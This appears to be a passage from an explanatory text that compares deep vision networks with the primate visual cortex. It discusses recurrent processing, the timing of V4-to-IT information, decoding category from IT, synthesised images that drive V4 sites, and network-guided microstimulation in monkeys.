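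When AlexNet classifies a photograph, each layer computes its activity once. The brain keeps working on the same photograph for hundreds of milliseconds, and signals travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) describe how information about an object emerges in stages: first features such as parts of a face, then the object's category, then its individual identity. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) point out that a feedforward network, which has no backward or sideways connections, analyses each frame of a video separately, so it cannot use earlier frames to interpret later ones.

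Recurrence seems to matter even for recognising a single photograph. For *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (2019), Kar, Kubilius and colleagues collected hundreds of images that monkeys and people recognised well but feedforward networks did not. The objects in these images could be decoded from activity in the monkeys' IT about 30 milliseconds later than those in images that the networks also handled well. Feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly. Kietzmann and colleagues (2019) found that recurrent networks captured the changing activity of the human visual system better than feedforward networks with the same number of weights.

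A delay of 30 milliseconds fits the idea that difficult images need extra rounds of processing. But very deep feedforward networks also predicted the late IT activity better than shallower ones. A recurrent network is equivalent to a deeper feedforward network whose layers share their weights, so extra layers can partly substitute for extra time. Even if the brain relies on recurrence, a feedforward network may therefore take similar steps, although the brain would reuse the same cells for several of them.

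Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, found that even the first tenth of a second is more complicated than the usual picture of one area handing its result to the next. They implanted up to 16 grids of 64 electrodes in V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys and showed them 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. To find out when V4 passes new information to IT, they compared two predictions of IT's activity Y at time t:

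- from IT's own earlier activity: Ŷₜ = W Yₜ₋ₔ
- from IT's and V4's earlier activity: Ŷₜ = W_r Yₜ₋ₔ + W_i Xₜ₋ₔ

Here X is the activity in V4 and d is the delay. If including V4 improves the prediction, V4 held information that was not yet present in IT.

V4 activity improved the prediction of IT activity in two separate periods. V4 activity 46 milliseconds after the photograph appeared predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 120. The early predictions grouped the photographs the way the early layers of a ResNet18 do, and the later predictions grouped them more the way its late layers do. One brain area can therefore resemble different layers of a network at different moments. An encoding score that averages IT activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds, like the one Yamins and colleagues used in 2014, combines these stages.

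Anthes and colleagues then tried to read the category of each photograph from IT. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| What the decoder received | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The best single 10-millisecond window | Linear | 23.5% |
| Average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds | Linear | 24.6% |
| The same average | Recurrent network | 25.4% |
| 20 time points, shuffled during training | Recurrent network | 30% |
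| 20 time points in order | Recurrent network | 42.5% |

The recurrent decoder did barely better than the linear one when both received the average, so its advantage did not come merely from being more flexible. Adding time points helped a little, and putting them in order helped much more. The way IT's activity changes over time therefore carries category information that its average lacks.

This does not prove that the brain uses that information, because a decoder can pick up signals that later brain areas don't use. The link between V4 and IT is also a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and both areas could be responding to a third one. But if later areas use the sequence, a network that produces a single pattern per layer omits part of the brain's computation, however well that pattern predicts the average response.

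### Images designed to drive chosen cells

Researchers can test a network more strictly by using it to control the brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, fitted a network to recordings from sites in monkeys' V4, then adjusted the pixels of an image until the network predicted a very strong response at one chosen site. When they showed these images to the monkeys, the sites responded about 40% more strongly on average than they had to natural images. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping the responses of its neighbours low. They had less success with this, but still achieved considerable control, even over sites that respond to the same part of the view.

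The synthetic images look like swirling textures, very different from the photographs used for the fit. Searching for an extreme response also tends to expose a model's mistakes, because the search will pick out images for which the model wrongly predicts a strong response. If neurons respond to these images as predicted, that is better evidence for the network's predictions than a good encoding score on more photographs.

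Nevertheless, it is evidence about which image produces which response, not about the steps in between. Let g(x) be the network's prediction for image x. The search uses only g, changing each pixel according to its slope. A second network could compute the same g in a different way, for example with the hidden layer of a linear network remixed by Q. Its slopes would be identical, so from the same starting image the search would produce the same picture. The V4 cell would then respond in the same way, even though at most one of the two networks could take the same steps as cortex.

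### Stimulating the brain with a network as guide

Experimenters can also change brain activity directly. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a network to decide where to apply small electric currents in monkeys' IT. They trained versions of TDANN without labels. Neighbouring units in these networks respond alike, so a spot on the deepest layer could correspond to a spot on the cortex.

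The researchers recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 images, then moved a simulated grid of electrodes over the network's layer until its responses matched the real ones as closely as possible. To simulate the current, they changed the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) × exp(−d/λ).

Here r_base is the normal firing rate, f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into extra firing, and λ is the distance at which the effect falls to 37% of its value at the electrode. They set the maximum firing rate, r_max, to 200 spikes per second.

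For the behavioural test, the researchers made sequences of seven images that changed gradually from one extreme to the other. A monkey saw an image and chose which extreme the image resembled more. The network predicted how far a current at each site would push the choices towards one extreme, and the researchers tested the most promising combinations of site and sequence.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
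|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | Two | One |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Average shift in the monkeys' choices | Not significantly above zero | Significantly above zero (p = 0.043, effect size 0.67) |

In the first experiment, the network predicted which combinations would have larger effects, accounting for about 30% of the variation, but the stimulation did not reliably push choices in the intended direction. In the second, the stimulation reliably pushed choices in that direction, by two thirds of a standard deviation on average, but the network no longer predicted which combinations would work best. The second monkey could not take part because its implants were failing.

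The researchers did not test randomly chosen sites and sequences, so it is unclear how much the network contributed to the shift. They also made each image sequence directly from the monkey's recordings, by finding images that should raise or lower activity at the chosen site. Stimulating a site may push choices towards images the site already prefers, and the recordings alone might have been enough to predict that shift.

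Even so, microstimulation comes closer to the fifth grade of sameness than image synthesis does, because it tests whether corresponding parts have corresponding effects on a decision. Synthetic images test only the response to an input. The correlation in the first experiment is modest evidence that the effects do correspond. But it concerns the path from IT to the monkey's choice, and a network could model that path correctly while producing its IT-like activity through steps the brain doesn't use.

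To test those earlier steps, researchers would have to interfere with an earlier area and see whether later cells change as the network predicts. In InceptionV1's curve circuit, removing the line detectors and early curve detectors should stop the final curve detectors from responding normally. A neuroscientist could try the equivalent in the brain by silencing V2 cells that respond to lines and small curves while recording from curve-sensitive cells in V4. If the V4 cells kept their preferences, the cortex would have to be building them from other inputs.
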